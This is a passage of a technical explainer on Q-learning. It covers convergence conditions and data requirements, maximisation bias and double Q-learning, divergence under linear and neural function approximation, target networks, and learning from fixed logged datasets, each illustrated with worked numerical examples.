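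The theorem covers finite problems and a fixed behaviour policy. That policy must allow the learner to get from any state-action pair to any other without being locked into a regular cycle. The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. As in most practical programs, t counts all steps, whereas older proofs often count the visits to each pair separately. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the proof technique and is probably not necessary. For independently drawn samples, Zhang's proof allows any learning rates that meet the two classical conditions.

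The main restriction of the checked theorem is that the behaviour policy must be fixed. The theorem covers a stream of data from one unchanging policy. An epsilon-greedy learner changes its behaviour whenever a different action gets the highest estimated value, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary Q-learning with exploration, or Sarsa. The older proofs on paper cover Q-learning with either fixed or changing behaviour. Zhang expects that checking the case of changing behaviour would require major additions to his framework.

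### How much data the guarantee requires

A learning rate can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be useless in practice. One example is a single state with one action, which gives zero reward and leads back to the same state. The true value is 0, and the estimate starts at 1. There is no noise, so learning only has to remove the initial error.

| Learning rate on visit n | Visits to halve the error, γ = 0.9 | Visits to halve the error, γ = 0.99 |
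|---|---|---|
| 1/n | about 530 | about 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Constant 0.1 | 69 | 693 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | 10 | 100 |

The rate 1/n does badly because the targets are estimates. It gives an early, wrong target the same weight as a recent one, so the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1−γ). The last rate in the table also meets both conditions of the theorem, but it falls more slowly at first, so newer targets replace older ones.

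Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, give a bound for a suitable constant learning rate. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and one long run under a fixed behaviour policy. To bring every estimate within a distance e of its true value with high probability, the number of steps that suffices is of the order of

1/(μ (1 − γ)⁴ e²) + t_mix/(μ (1 − γ))

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here μ is the long-run share of steps that go to the least visited state-action pair. The mixing time, t_mix, is roughly how long it takes until the learner's whereabouts no longer depend on where it started.

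The bound contains the factor 1/μ, so rare pairs increase the amount of data it requires. If the rarest pair makes up one step in a million instead of one in a thousand, the bound requires 1,000 times as much data. The factor is smallest when the behaviour policy visits all pairs equally often, and it then equals the number of pairs. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) notes that the linear dependence on 1/μ cannot in general be improved. Epsilon-greedy exploration can make μ tiny. With four actions and ε = 0.1, a given non-greedy action has a probability of 0.025, so a situation that can only be reached by taking five such actions in a row occurs about once in 100 million attempts.

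Halving the permitted error e quadruples the first term. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that term by 10,000 if e stays the same. This factor somewhat overstates the added difficulty, because the highest possible value also rises from 10 to 100. If e grows in proportion, the factor is 100.

The second term hardly depends on the desired accuracy. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) interpret it as a warm-up period, after which one continuous run is about as useful as independent samples. They also report a matching lower bound for the first term, so a better analysis of the same algorithm would not remove it.

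These are worst-case figures for making the whole table accurate. Learning a good policy may take much less data, because the robot's estimate for a hopeless route can be imprecise as long as it doesn't make the route look good. But if the rarely visited pair lies on the best route, the learner still needs enough visits to that pair, however much data that takes.

### Cliff walking

The convergence theorems also do not cover how much reward a learner collects while exploring. Sutton and Barto's textbook compares Q-learning and Sarsa on a small task called cliff walking. The version in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten cells between are a cliff. Every ordinary step earns −1, and a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the learner back to the start. There is no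 discounting, and both methods explore with ε = 0.1.

The shortest safe route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13, while a detour along the top row takes 17. Q-learning learns the edge route, and Sarsa learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. Yet during training Sarsa earns roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning about −50, because Q-learning keeps falling off the cliff.

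In each cell beside the cliff, the learner chooses at random with probability 0.1, and one of the four actions leads over the edge, so the risk is 0.1/4 = 0.025 per step. Over ten cells, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. This assumes one straight pass along the edge, and random moves up or back complicate the real walk a little. Still, a 22% chance of losing 100 points outweighs the benefit of saving four steps.

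The edge route is worthwhile only when exploration is very rare. A route one row further from the cliff takes 15 steps, two more than the edge route. A fall loses about 105 points, including the steps needed to regain the lost ground, so the expected loss from falls on the edge route is about 10 × (ε/4) × 105. This is less than 2 only if ε is below about 0.8%.

Both methods learn correct values, Q-learning for a learner that will stop exploring and Sarsa for the learner as it now behaves, including its random moves. Q-learning's greedy policy earns −13 when run without random moves. If ε fell gradually to zero, both methods would end up on the edge route.

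Singh and colleagues give an even smaller example, with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. In one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 if the learner never explores. If it explores half of the time in the same environment, going left becomes slightly better, at 58.8 against 58.6, because going right leads to a state where a random move loses a lot of reward.

The values to learn therefore depend on how the policy will be used. If exploration ends with training, Q-learning learns the right values, though the agent may perform badly during training. If the random moves will continue, the right values also depend on what causes them. When a robot's wheels slip in 2.5% of its steps, for example, the slips are part of the environment. Q-learning will account for them and learn to keep away from the edge, provided that the log records the action the robot intended. If the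 log records the slip as a deliberate choice, Q-learning will compute values as if the greedy policy could avoid it. Logs in which a person has overridden the learner's action raise a similar problem.

### Maximisation bias

Q-learning also tends to overrate its options while its estimates are noisy. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest true value is 0, but the highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 on average. This is the *maximisation bias*. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, a 2010 paper, derives the general formula, which for this case becomes

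E[highest estimate] = ∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

The factor φ(x) is the probability density of one estimate at x, and Φ(x)⁹ is the probability that the other nine are lower. The factor of 10 is there because any of the ten can be the highest. The winner of an auction often pays too much for the same reason, since the winning bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most.

The bias enters the update target and spreads to the estimates for earlier states. With γ = 0.9, the target for an action leading to this state is too high by 1.39 on average. If every state had ten equally good actions with estimates that stayed this noisy, the average error B would settle at about 13.9, the solution of B = 0.9 × (B + 1.54).

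This does not contradict the convergence theorem, because the noise fades as data accumulate. With 100 independent samples behind each of the ten estimates, the expected maximum falls from 1.54 to 0.154. But the bias can last a long time, as van Hasselt showed with a simulated game of roulette. The player can make any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which earns nothing. After 100,000 updates of every action, with γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning still valued every bet at more than 22 dollars. With a rate that falls more slowly, 1/n^0.8, the bets were valued at about 9.60 dollars, so the greedy policy would still keep gambling.

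Plenty of experience did not remove the roulette learner's bias, because the maximum over 170 noisy estimates kept feeding errors back into all of them. The bias therefore differs from the deliberate optimism that makes a learner try unfamiliar actions, which is meant to wear off with experience.

Li and colleagues prove that overestimation can make Q-learning need more data, even on a problem with four states. One state has two identical actions, and taking the maximum of their noisy estimates pushes its value up. In the worst case, the data Q-learning needs grow as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, whereas methods that first estimate a model of the environment need only 1/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.99, Q-learning therefore needs 100 times as much data, up to constants and logarithms. This gap disappears when each state has only one action, because Q-learning then has no maximum to take.

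### Double Q-learning

The bias arises because the same noisy number both selects an action and serves as its value. Van Hasselt's remedy, *double Q-learning*, separates the two jobs. The learner keeps two tables, A and B, and flips a coin at each step to decide which one to update. To update A, it finds the action that looks best according to A, but uses B's estimate of that action's value:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a) ],  where a* is the best action in s′ according to A

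When B is updated, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so there is no reason to expect an action with lucky rewards in A's data to have had them in B's too. In the example with ten worthless actions, the action selected using A is still the one A overestimates most, but B's estimate of that action averages 0, the correct value.

When the actions differ in value, the double estimate is too low on average. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and both tables have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Table A picks the worse action about 24% of the time, so table B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76, below the true maximum of 1. The ordinary maximum over one table averages 1.20. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is never too high on average in this kind of problem, and is too low whenever an inferior action might be picked.

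Underestimates tend to do less damage than overestimates. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that greedy selection favours overestimated actions and so passes their errors on. Double Q-learning converges to Q* under essentially the same conditions as Q-learning, as long as both tables receive infinitely many updates for every state-action pair.

In the roulette game, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning. Van Hasselt also tested it on a small grid where every step before the goal earned −12 or +10 at random. Over 10,000 steps, it collected far more reward than Q-learning, although its estimate of the starting state's value was not much more accurate. Its errors evidently distorted the ranking of the actions less, and a greedy policy uses only that ranking.

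Double Q-learning splits the data between two tables, so each learns from only half of it. The learner can recover some of the loss by averaging the tables when it chooses an action. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) reports better results on a maximisation-bias example after also doubling the learning rate. It is less clear whether double Q-learning generally needs less data than Q-learning. Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that the existing analysis did not establish such an advantage.

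Double DQN, a variant of the Atari-playing program DQN, partly applied this idea to neural networks. It selects the next action with its current network and evaluates that action with the delayed copy that DQN already keeps. Because the copy is an older version of the same network, the two share many errors and some overestimation remains. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trained two sets of value estimates on separately drawn batches of experience, each using the other in its targets. This method scored higher than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. The two sets were still not fully separate, because they shared most of one network and drew on the same replay buffer.

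## What changes when values are approximated

A table needs one entry for every state-action pair, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or a patient's history. With *function approximation*, the learner instead computes its estimates using a formula or neural network that has far fewer adjustable numbers (*weights* or *parameters*) than there are pairs. The formula for the update target stays the same, and each target still doesn't depend on the behaviour policy. But how often each pair appears in the data now affects which values the estimates converge to, and whether they converge at all.

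### Shared weights and the data distribution

In the simplest case, each pair (s,a) has a list of numbers φ(s,a), called its *features*, and the estimate Q(s,a) is a weighted sum of them. The weights θ (theta) are what the learner adjusts. *Linear Q-learning* changes them by

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ] φ(s,a)

The bracket is the same as in the table version. Multiplying it by φ(s,a) spreads the correction over all the weights used in the estimate, so the update also changes the estimate of every other pair that uses those weights. A table is the special case where each pair has its own weight.

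Suppose the delivery robot uses one weight for driving forward in either corridor. The true values are 4 in the short corridor and 6 in the long one. The shared estimate settles at 4.2 if 90% of the recorded drives went through the short corridor, and at 5.8 if 10% did. A table with a separate value for each corridor would reach 4 and 6 in both cases. More data in the same proportions would not change the shared estimate.

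In general, linear Q-learning can come to rest only where its average update is zero:

Σ d(s,a) × [ expected target − Q(s,a) ] × φ(s,a) = 0

Here d(s,a) is the share of records with the state-action pair (s,a), and the sum runs over all pairs. In a table, each bracket has to be zero, so d doesn't affect the solution as long as it is positive for every pair. With shared weights, the errors of different pairs only have to cancel out in the sum, so the solution depends on how d weights them.

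This condition is the *projected Bellman equation*. Lee and Lim (2026) show in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that its solutions are the weights that a fitting procedure leaves unchanged. The procedure computes the expected targets from the current weights, then finds the weights that best fit those targets, with each pair's squared error multiplied by d. The ordinary Bellman optimality equation always has exactly one solution, but the projected one can have several or none.

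### A two-state example that diverges

In the corridor example, the trip ends after the drive, so the target does not depend on any estimate. With bootstrapping, an update can also change its own target. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a minimal example in 1997, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to explain this problem.

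State A leads to state B, and all rewards are zero. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w. Both true values are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. Suppose the learner updates only A. Its target is γ × 2w, so w changes in proportion to

2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w

With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% at every update. If w starts at 1, the target for A is 1.8 and the error is 0.8, so the update raises w to 1.08. That raises the estimate for A by 0.08 but the target by 0.144, so the error grows to 0.864. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. A negative w moves away from zero just as fast. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and w diverges for any γ above 1/2.

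Estimates stored in a table would not diverge on these data. The estimate for B would stay at its initial value because the learner never updates it, and the estimate for A would settle at an incorrect value, 0.9 times the estimate for B.

If B leads back to itself, its target is 1.8w and its estimate is 2w, so each update in B shrinks w by 4%. At γ = 0.9, the learner needs roughly two updates in B for every one in A to stop w from growing. A learner that follows the process through long episodes spends most of its time in B and easily makes that many. If a log contains A often and B seldom, it provides too few updates in B, and w keeps growing even though every target is correct given the current weights.

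*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why, in general, on-policy data are safe when the learner is evaluating a fixed policy with linear values. The argument uses the average squared error over the states in the data. If the data come from that policy and its visits have settled into their long-run proportions, the next states in the records have the same distribution as the states themselves. The errors in the targets are therefore at most γ times as large, on average, as the errors in the estimates. Fitting the targets by least squares does not enlarge them again, so the error shrinks every round. The example does not meet this condition, because all the weight is on A, where the error is w, but the next state is always B, where it is 2w.

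How far the data may stray from on-policy depends on the discount factor. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, study the evaluation of a fixed policy in environments where every possible move between two states can also happen in reverse. For each pair of neighbouring states, they compare the odds of moving one way rather than back in the data with the odds under the target policy. If the two never differ by more than a factor c, the unmodified method converges for

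γ < 2/(c + 1)

On-policy data have c = 1, which allows any γ below 1. With c = 1.5, the guarantee holds for γ below 0.8. At γ = 0.99, c can be at most about 1.02, so the data have to be nearly on-policy. Many learners that violate the condition will still converge.

### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

A counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995 shows that estimates can diverge even when the learner has more weights than states, so having only one weight for two states is not a general explanation for the divergence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the counterexample as a star of six states. Under the target policy, the five outer states all lead to a hub, and the hub leads back to itself. The data contain every state equally often, and all rewards are zero. The estimated value is w₀ + 2wᵢ for outer state i and 2w₀ + w₆ for the hub.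 With these seven weights, the learner can represent any set of values for the six states, including the correct ones.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and all weights start at 1 except w₆, which starts at 10. The outer estimates are then 3, the hub's estimate is 12, and every target is 11.88. The update for each of the five outer states raises the shared weight w₀ in proportion to that state's error of 8.88, while the hub's update lowers it in proportion to only 0.24. After one round of updates with a step size of 0.01, the outer estimates have risen by 0.80 and the hub's by 0.88, so the gap between them has widened. With further updates, the weights grow without bound.

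Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the combination behind these failures the *deadly triad*. It consists of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. According to the survey, any two of the three are safe together:

- A table with bootstrapping and off-policy data is ordinary Q-learning, which converges.
- Function approximation with bootstrapping is safe on on-policy data. The survey credits this for the success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from its own games.
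- Function approximation with off-policy data is safe if the learner fits complete returns, which do not move when the weights change. It then needs importance sampling, with the high variance that entails.

Q-learning from a log with a neural network combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, known as the deadly triad. With this combination, the value estimates can diverge, but they don't always. DQN also combines all three, and it learned to play many Atari games.

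### How often Atari agents diverged

To explain DQN's success, Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three replications of each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They used the term *soft divergence* for estimates that exceeded this bound.

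Plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the network it is training, crossed the threshold in 61% of runs. No run of any variant produced estimates too large for the computer to represent. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example can behave the same way if the learner has a second adjustable number u and estimates each value as w(φ + u), where φ is 1 for A and 2 for B. The values then rise steeply before converging to zero.

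| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 1 step → after 10 steps | 94% → 21% |
| Small network → larger network | 53% → 67% |
| Uniform replay → strongly prioritised replay | 52% → 77% |

Longer returns helped because they rely less on bootstrapping. The result for network size contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that a larger network would behave more like a table. *Prioritised replay* draws records with large errors more often, which moves the training data further from the distribution the agent's policy produces. Prioritised replay raised the rate for double Q-learning as well, from 2% to 23%.

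Taking the targets from a separate, older copy of the network reduced soft divergence, and so did correcting the maximisation bias. Soft divergence still occurred in 33% of runs with a variant that corrected the bias without using the copy's values, compared with about 10% for double Q-learning with the copy.

Agents with impossible value estimates usually scored poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, apparently because they still ranked the actions correctly. Larger networks produced more impossible values and also the best scores.

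These results come from short runs with small networks in 2018, and the percentages are averages over settings that the researchers varied on purpose. They therefore cannot be used to predict how often a modern system fails. The results are also weak evidence about learning from logs, because the agents chose a random action only 1% of the time and kept adding their own recent play to the replay buffer, so their data stayed fairly close to the greedy policy. The results for prioritised replay are the most relevant to logs, because they show the effect of changing the distribution of the training data.

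### What a target network can and cannot do

The older copy that DQN uses for its targets is called a *target network*. DQN refreshes this copy at intervals, and between refreshes the learner solves an ordinary regression problem. Some other programs instead let the copy follow the trained network slowly.

In the two-state example with updates only in A, the frozen target is 1.8 times the old w. Between refreshes, w approaches that value and levels off. With a refresh every 100 updates, w grows by a factor of 1.8 per 100 updates, compared with 2,200 without a target network. After 1,000 updates, it is 357 times its starting value. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the target network slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

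A full theory of target networks is still missing. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that policy evaluation converges, even with off-policy data and nonlinear networks, under regularity conditions and with a well-tuned refresh rate. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proves that linear Q-learning converges to an exact solution of the projected Bellman equation if the target stays frozen long enough between refreshes. The main condition is that repeatedly fitting to frozen targets is itself stable. The two-state example doesn't meet this condition, because each fit multiplies w by 1.8.

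Freezing the targets for a long time can even cause divergence. Lee and Lim give an example with two states whose estimated values are θ and −10θ. Both states lead to the second, and 99% of the records come from the first. With γ = 0.9, each complete fit to frozen targets multiplies θ by about −4, so θ alternates in sign and grows. Plain Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 reaches the correct answer, zero, in one update averaged over the records.

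### When the behaviour policy can adapt

For almost 30 years after Baird's example, researchers widely believed that unmodified linear Q-learning could diverge even when the learner chose its own actions. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the weights stay bounded if the behaviour policy follows the estimates in a particular way. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives a rate at which the weights approach the bounded region.

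The policy picks a random action with a small probability ε. Otherwise it uses a *softmax* rule, which gives higher probability to actions with higher estimates. Once the weights are large, the rule divides the estimates by the overall size of the weights, so scaling up all the weights does not change the policy. If ε is small enough and the rule favours high estimates strongly enough, the policy is close to greedy. The data then come from nearly the same policy that the update target uses, much as in on-policy learning, and weights that have become too large shrink on average.

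Liu and colleagues also ran this learner on a seven-state version of Baird's example, and the weights stayed bounded in ten runs of 1,500 steps. The theorem requires no target network, replay buffer or other change to the update. But it guarantees only that the weights end up in a bounded region, where they may keep moving, and it does not establish how good the greedy policy will be.

The learner can settle on a bad policy even when its features can represent the true values exactly. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, construct a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, where the goal is to minimise cost. The learner's first feature is the true optimal action value, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right, and its second is the optimal action value for a different set of costs. With the nearly greedy kind of behaviour policy just described,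 the projected Bellman equation has a second solution at about (0.008, 0.994), which puts almost all the weight on the wrong feature.

The wrong solution survives because the costs implied by its values match the real costs for the actions its greedy policy takes. They differ only for the other two actions, which the learner now tries too rarely to discover its mistake. In the first state, for example, the optimal action costs 1.03, but the wrong values imply a cost of 4.49. The resulting policy has a total discounted cost of 3.68 from the second state, compared with 1.92 for the optimal policy. Mehta and Meyn ran the learner 500 times from a starting point chosen to lie between the solutions, and about half of the runs ended near each one. They suggest training several times and keeping the policy that performs best, but someone with only a log can't run the policies to compare them.

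### When the behaviour policy is fixed

In the same problem, a behaviour policy that always acts at random leads to a single solution close to the true one, because it keeps trying actions that expose the wrong values. Mehta and Meyn stress that no theory explains this success, and they prove that fixed behaviour policies can fail in other ways. Even with a single weight, the projected Bellman equation may have two solutions, one or none.

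A log with one state is enough to show this. Suppose the learner can go left or right, each action earns 1 and leads back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. Both true values are 10. The learner estimates left as θ and right as 2θ. For positive θ, right has the higher estimate, so every target is 1 + 1.8θ. The error is 1 + 0.8θ for left and 1 − 0.2θ for right. If 90% of the records are left moves, the average update is proportional to

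0.9 × (1 + 0.8θ) + 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.2θ) = 1.1 + 0.68θ

The expected update to θ is positive whether θ is positive or negative, so no solution exists and θ grows forever. The outcome depends on the proportions of transitions in the log.

| Share of left moves in the log | Solution for θ | Estimates for left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | grow without bound |
| 50% | none | grow without bound |
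| 20% | 11.25 | 11.3, 22.5 |
| 10% | 6.79 | 6.8, 13.6 |

A solution exists only if fewer than a third of the records are left moves. All of these logs contain both actions, and adding more records in the same proportions would not change this. If each action earns −1 instead and 90% of the records are left moves, there are two solutions, at θ = −3.5 and θ = 1.6. A learner that starts above 1.6 diverges, and one that starts below it settles at θ = −3.5. Its estimates for the two actions are then −3.5 and −7.1, although the true value of both is −10.

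*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gave an early condition under which linear Q-learning converges with a fixed behaviour policy. As Liu and colleagues state it, the average squared estimate over the recorded actions must exceed γ² times the average squared estimate of the greedy actions in the same states, for every setting of the weights. In the one-state log, this requires that fewer than about 25% of the moves are left. Such conditions remove much of the reason for learning from someone else's data because, as Liu and colleagues observe, the behaviour policy typically has to be close to optimal, in some sense, to satisfy them.

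Lee and Lim's condition can be less restrictive. Under any one greedy policy, the average update applies a fixed linear map to the errors, and the map changes when the policy does. If no sequence of these maps can make the errors grow in the long run, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution and the average updates converge to it. But the maps depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which anyone working from a log would have to estimate.

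The boundedness theorems give little reason to expect bounded estimates when learning from logged data, because they depend on a behaviour policy that changes with the estimates, and the policy that produced a log can't change after the recording ends. Whether a solution exists and whether the updates reach it depend on how the features and the discount factor interact with the proportions of states and actions in the log. If the estimates diverge, the log's owner cannot correct those proportions by using the learned policy to collect new data.

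### Remedies and their price

One remedy is to change the direction of the update. Q-learning treats the target as a constant, although the target also depends on the weights. Baird's *residual gradient* methods account for this dependence and reduce the average squared difference between estimates and targets. With these methods, w in the two-state example shrinks by 6.4% per update instead of growing by 8%.

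The method converges slowly, and generally to values that differ from the solution of the projected Bellman equation. It also needs two independent outcomes for each recorded state-action pair. With only one, the squared difference includes the randomness of the outcome as well as the learner's error, and the method cannot separate the two. A simulator can repeat a step from the same state, but a hospital's records show only one outcome for each decision.

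*Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation* (Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2010) introduces Greedy-GQ, an algorithm that does not need a second outcome. It keeps a second set of weights that learns to predict the average error from the features, and uses this prediction to correct each update for its effect on the target. In the two-state example, once the second weight is accurate, the correction turns a change of +0.8w into 0.8w − 0.9 × 0.8w × 2 = −0.64w, before multiplying by the step size. The computation per update grows only in proportion to the number of features. The analysis assumes a fixed behaviour policy, which suits logs from a single unchanging source.

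Greedy-GQ adds a second step size to tune, and its guarantee is weaker. It reduces the *projected Bellman error*, which measures how far the weights are from solving the projected Bellman equation. This error can have several local minima, and the theorem guarantees only that the weights approach points where its slope is zero. In the one-state log with 90% left moves and rewards of 1, the only such point is θ = 0. Greedy-GQ would converge there and value both actions at 0, although their true value is 10.

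*Regularisation* adds a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that linear Q-learning converges when this penalty is combined with a slowly changing target network and limits on the size of the weights. However, it converges to the solution of a modified equation, which depends on the strength of the penalty. In the one-state log, a penalty of strength η (eta) changes the average update to 1.1 + 0.68θ − ηθ. The estimates for left and right become 55 and 110 when η is 0.7, 3.4 and 6.9 when it is 1, and 0.8 and 1.7 when it is 2. The algorithm provides no way to tell which η would bring them close to 10.

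Zhang and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Zico Kolter showing that, when evaluating a fixed policy, the unpenalised solution can be wrong by any amount if the features cannot represent the true values exactly and the behaviour policy is far from the target policy. Besides adding stability, the penalty puts an upper bound on this error, though the bound is very loose if some state-action pairs are rare in the data.

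Another approach is to reweight the records so that they resemble on-policy data. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) does this for a fixed target policy, and errors then shrink as they would with on-policy data, even with nonlinear approximators. The learner has to know or estimate how much more often the target policy would visit each recorded pair than the data does. In Q-learning, the target policy also changes as the estimates change.

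A designer can instead restrict the approximator. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) builds on the older idea of computing every estimate as a weighted average of stored values. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the approximator cannot estimate B as twice the value of A. Errors then shrink by the factor γ, as they do in a table, and Wang proves convergence from a single run of a fixed behaviour policy. That policy must still explore the whole state space, and the method's accuracy is limited by how well the averages can represent the true values. In one application, Wang freezes a pretrained neural network and trains only the output layer.

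When the learner trains the whole network, the evidence is mostly experimental. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) traces divergence to the same feedback as in the two-state example, where an update raises its own target. In a plain network, an update at one input can strongly change the output at very distant inputs, because the network becomes nearly linear when its inputs are large. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, limits this effect. It kept Q-learning stable on a simulated walking task with a fixed dataset, and it takes little effort to add. It does not supply the outcomes of actions that are absent from the dataset.

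## What a fixed dataset can determine in theory

When Q-learning replays a fixed dataset forever, it learns the best policy for an artificial environment built from the counts in that dataset. How well this policy does in the real environment depends on which actions the data contain and how often. When values are stored in a table, theorists can calculate how much data is enough. With function approximation, even data that cover every policy may not be enough.

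### The environment that the data describe

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, define the artificial environment precisely. It has the same states and actions as the real one. If the dataset contains action a in state s, the probability of moving to s′ is

N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

where N(s,a) is the number of records of that pair and N(s,a,s′) is the number of those that led to s′. If the dataset never contains a in s, taking that action ends the episode and earns the initial value of Q(s,a). Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal action values of this environment if it draws records uniformly at random and its learning rates meet the usual conditions.

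The proof applies the ordinary Q-learning convergence theorem to replay. Every recorded state-action pair is replayed infinitely often, and its next states appear in their recorded proportions. The learner never updates an unrecorded pair, so the estimate for that pair stays at its initial value.

Suppose a state has three actions, each of which ends the episode, and the programmer has set all initial values to 5.

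| Action | Records | Average recorded return | True mean return | Q-learning estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 0 | none | unknown | 5 |

The greedy policy takes C because of a number the programmer chose. If C were unavailable, the policy would take B and earn 0.5 on average, although A earns 1.0. Replaying the same data more times would not change either choice.

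Low initial values only partly solve this problem. Initial values of zero would rule out C here, but if every reward is negative, zero makes each untried action look better than any tried one.

With function approximation, the estimate for an unrecorded action comes from records of other states and actions. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the best policy alternates between two actions and earns 1 on every second step. The dataset contains one record of each action, both from the best policy. A learner that estimates values by averaging over similar records therefore gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, these values are 5.26 and 4.74. Each value is correct in the state where its action was recorded. But the greedy policy takes the action valued at 5.26 in both states, while the best policy takes it in only one.

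### Joining parts of different trajectories

Fujimoto and colleagues propose a variant of Q-learning whose update target takes the maximum only over actions that the dataset contains in the next state. They prove that in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, this variant finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. One record of each pair is enough. The main condition is that every recorded next state either ends the episode or has at least one recorded action. Any dataset of complete trajectories meets this condition. From any recorded state, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy.

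The learned policy can also be better than every policy that contributed data. Suppose a delivery robot travels from a lobby through a hall to a dock. It can reach the hall by lift, for a reward of 4, or by ramp, for a reward of 1. It can then leave the hall through the front door, for a reward of 2, or the side door, for a reward of 5. The log contains two trips, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

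| Trip | Lobby to hall | Hall to dock | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded trip | Lift, 4 | Front door, 2 | 5.8 |
| Second recorded trip | Ramp, 1 | Side door, 5 | 5.5 |
| Learned policy | Lift, 4 | Side door, 5 | 8.5 |

The second trip gives the side door a value of 5. In the first trip, the lift leads to the hall, so the target for the lift is 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5. The learner has joined the first half of the first trip to the second half of the second. Averaging complete returns would give the lift a value of only 5.8, and a policy that copied the recorded actions in equal proportions would earn 5.65 on average.

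The learner can join the trips because they pass through the same recorded state. If the first robot was pulling a trolley too wide for the side door, and the log had no record of the trolley, the learner would still compute 8.5.

In a random environment, one record per state-action pair is no longer enough. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the estimate of a policy's value from the data is exact for every possible reward function only if the recorded transition frequencies equal the true probabilities at every state-action pair the policy visits. Matching them exactly may take infinitely many records.

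### Rare actions and pessimism

Restricting the learner to recorded actions removes C from the first example but leaves B, whose only record was lucky. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show how easily such luck can mislead a learner. In their example, the best action always pays 0.5 and makes up most of the data. Each of the other actions pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. If ten of these others appear once each, the chance that at least one of them paid 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, and the learner then prefers that action to the best one. The paper also proves that for every dataset size of 500 records or more, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the best action supplies about 91% of the records, yet choosing the action with the highest recorded average earns almost 0.3 less in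 expectation than choosing the best action.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss into three parts. For a single decision,

loss = (overestimate of the chosen action) + (underestimate of the best action) + (estimate for the best action − estimate for the chosen action)

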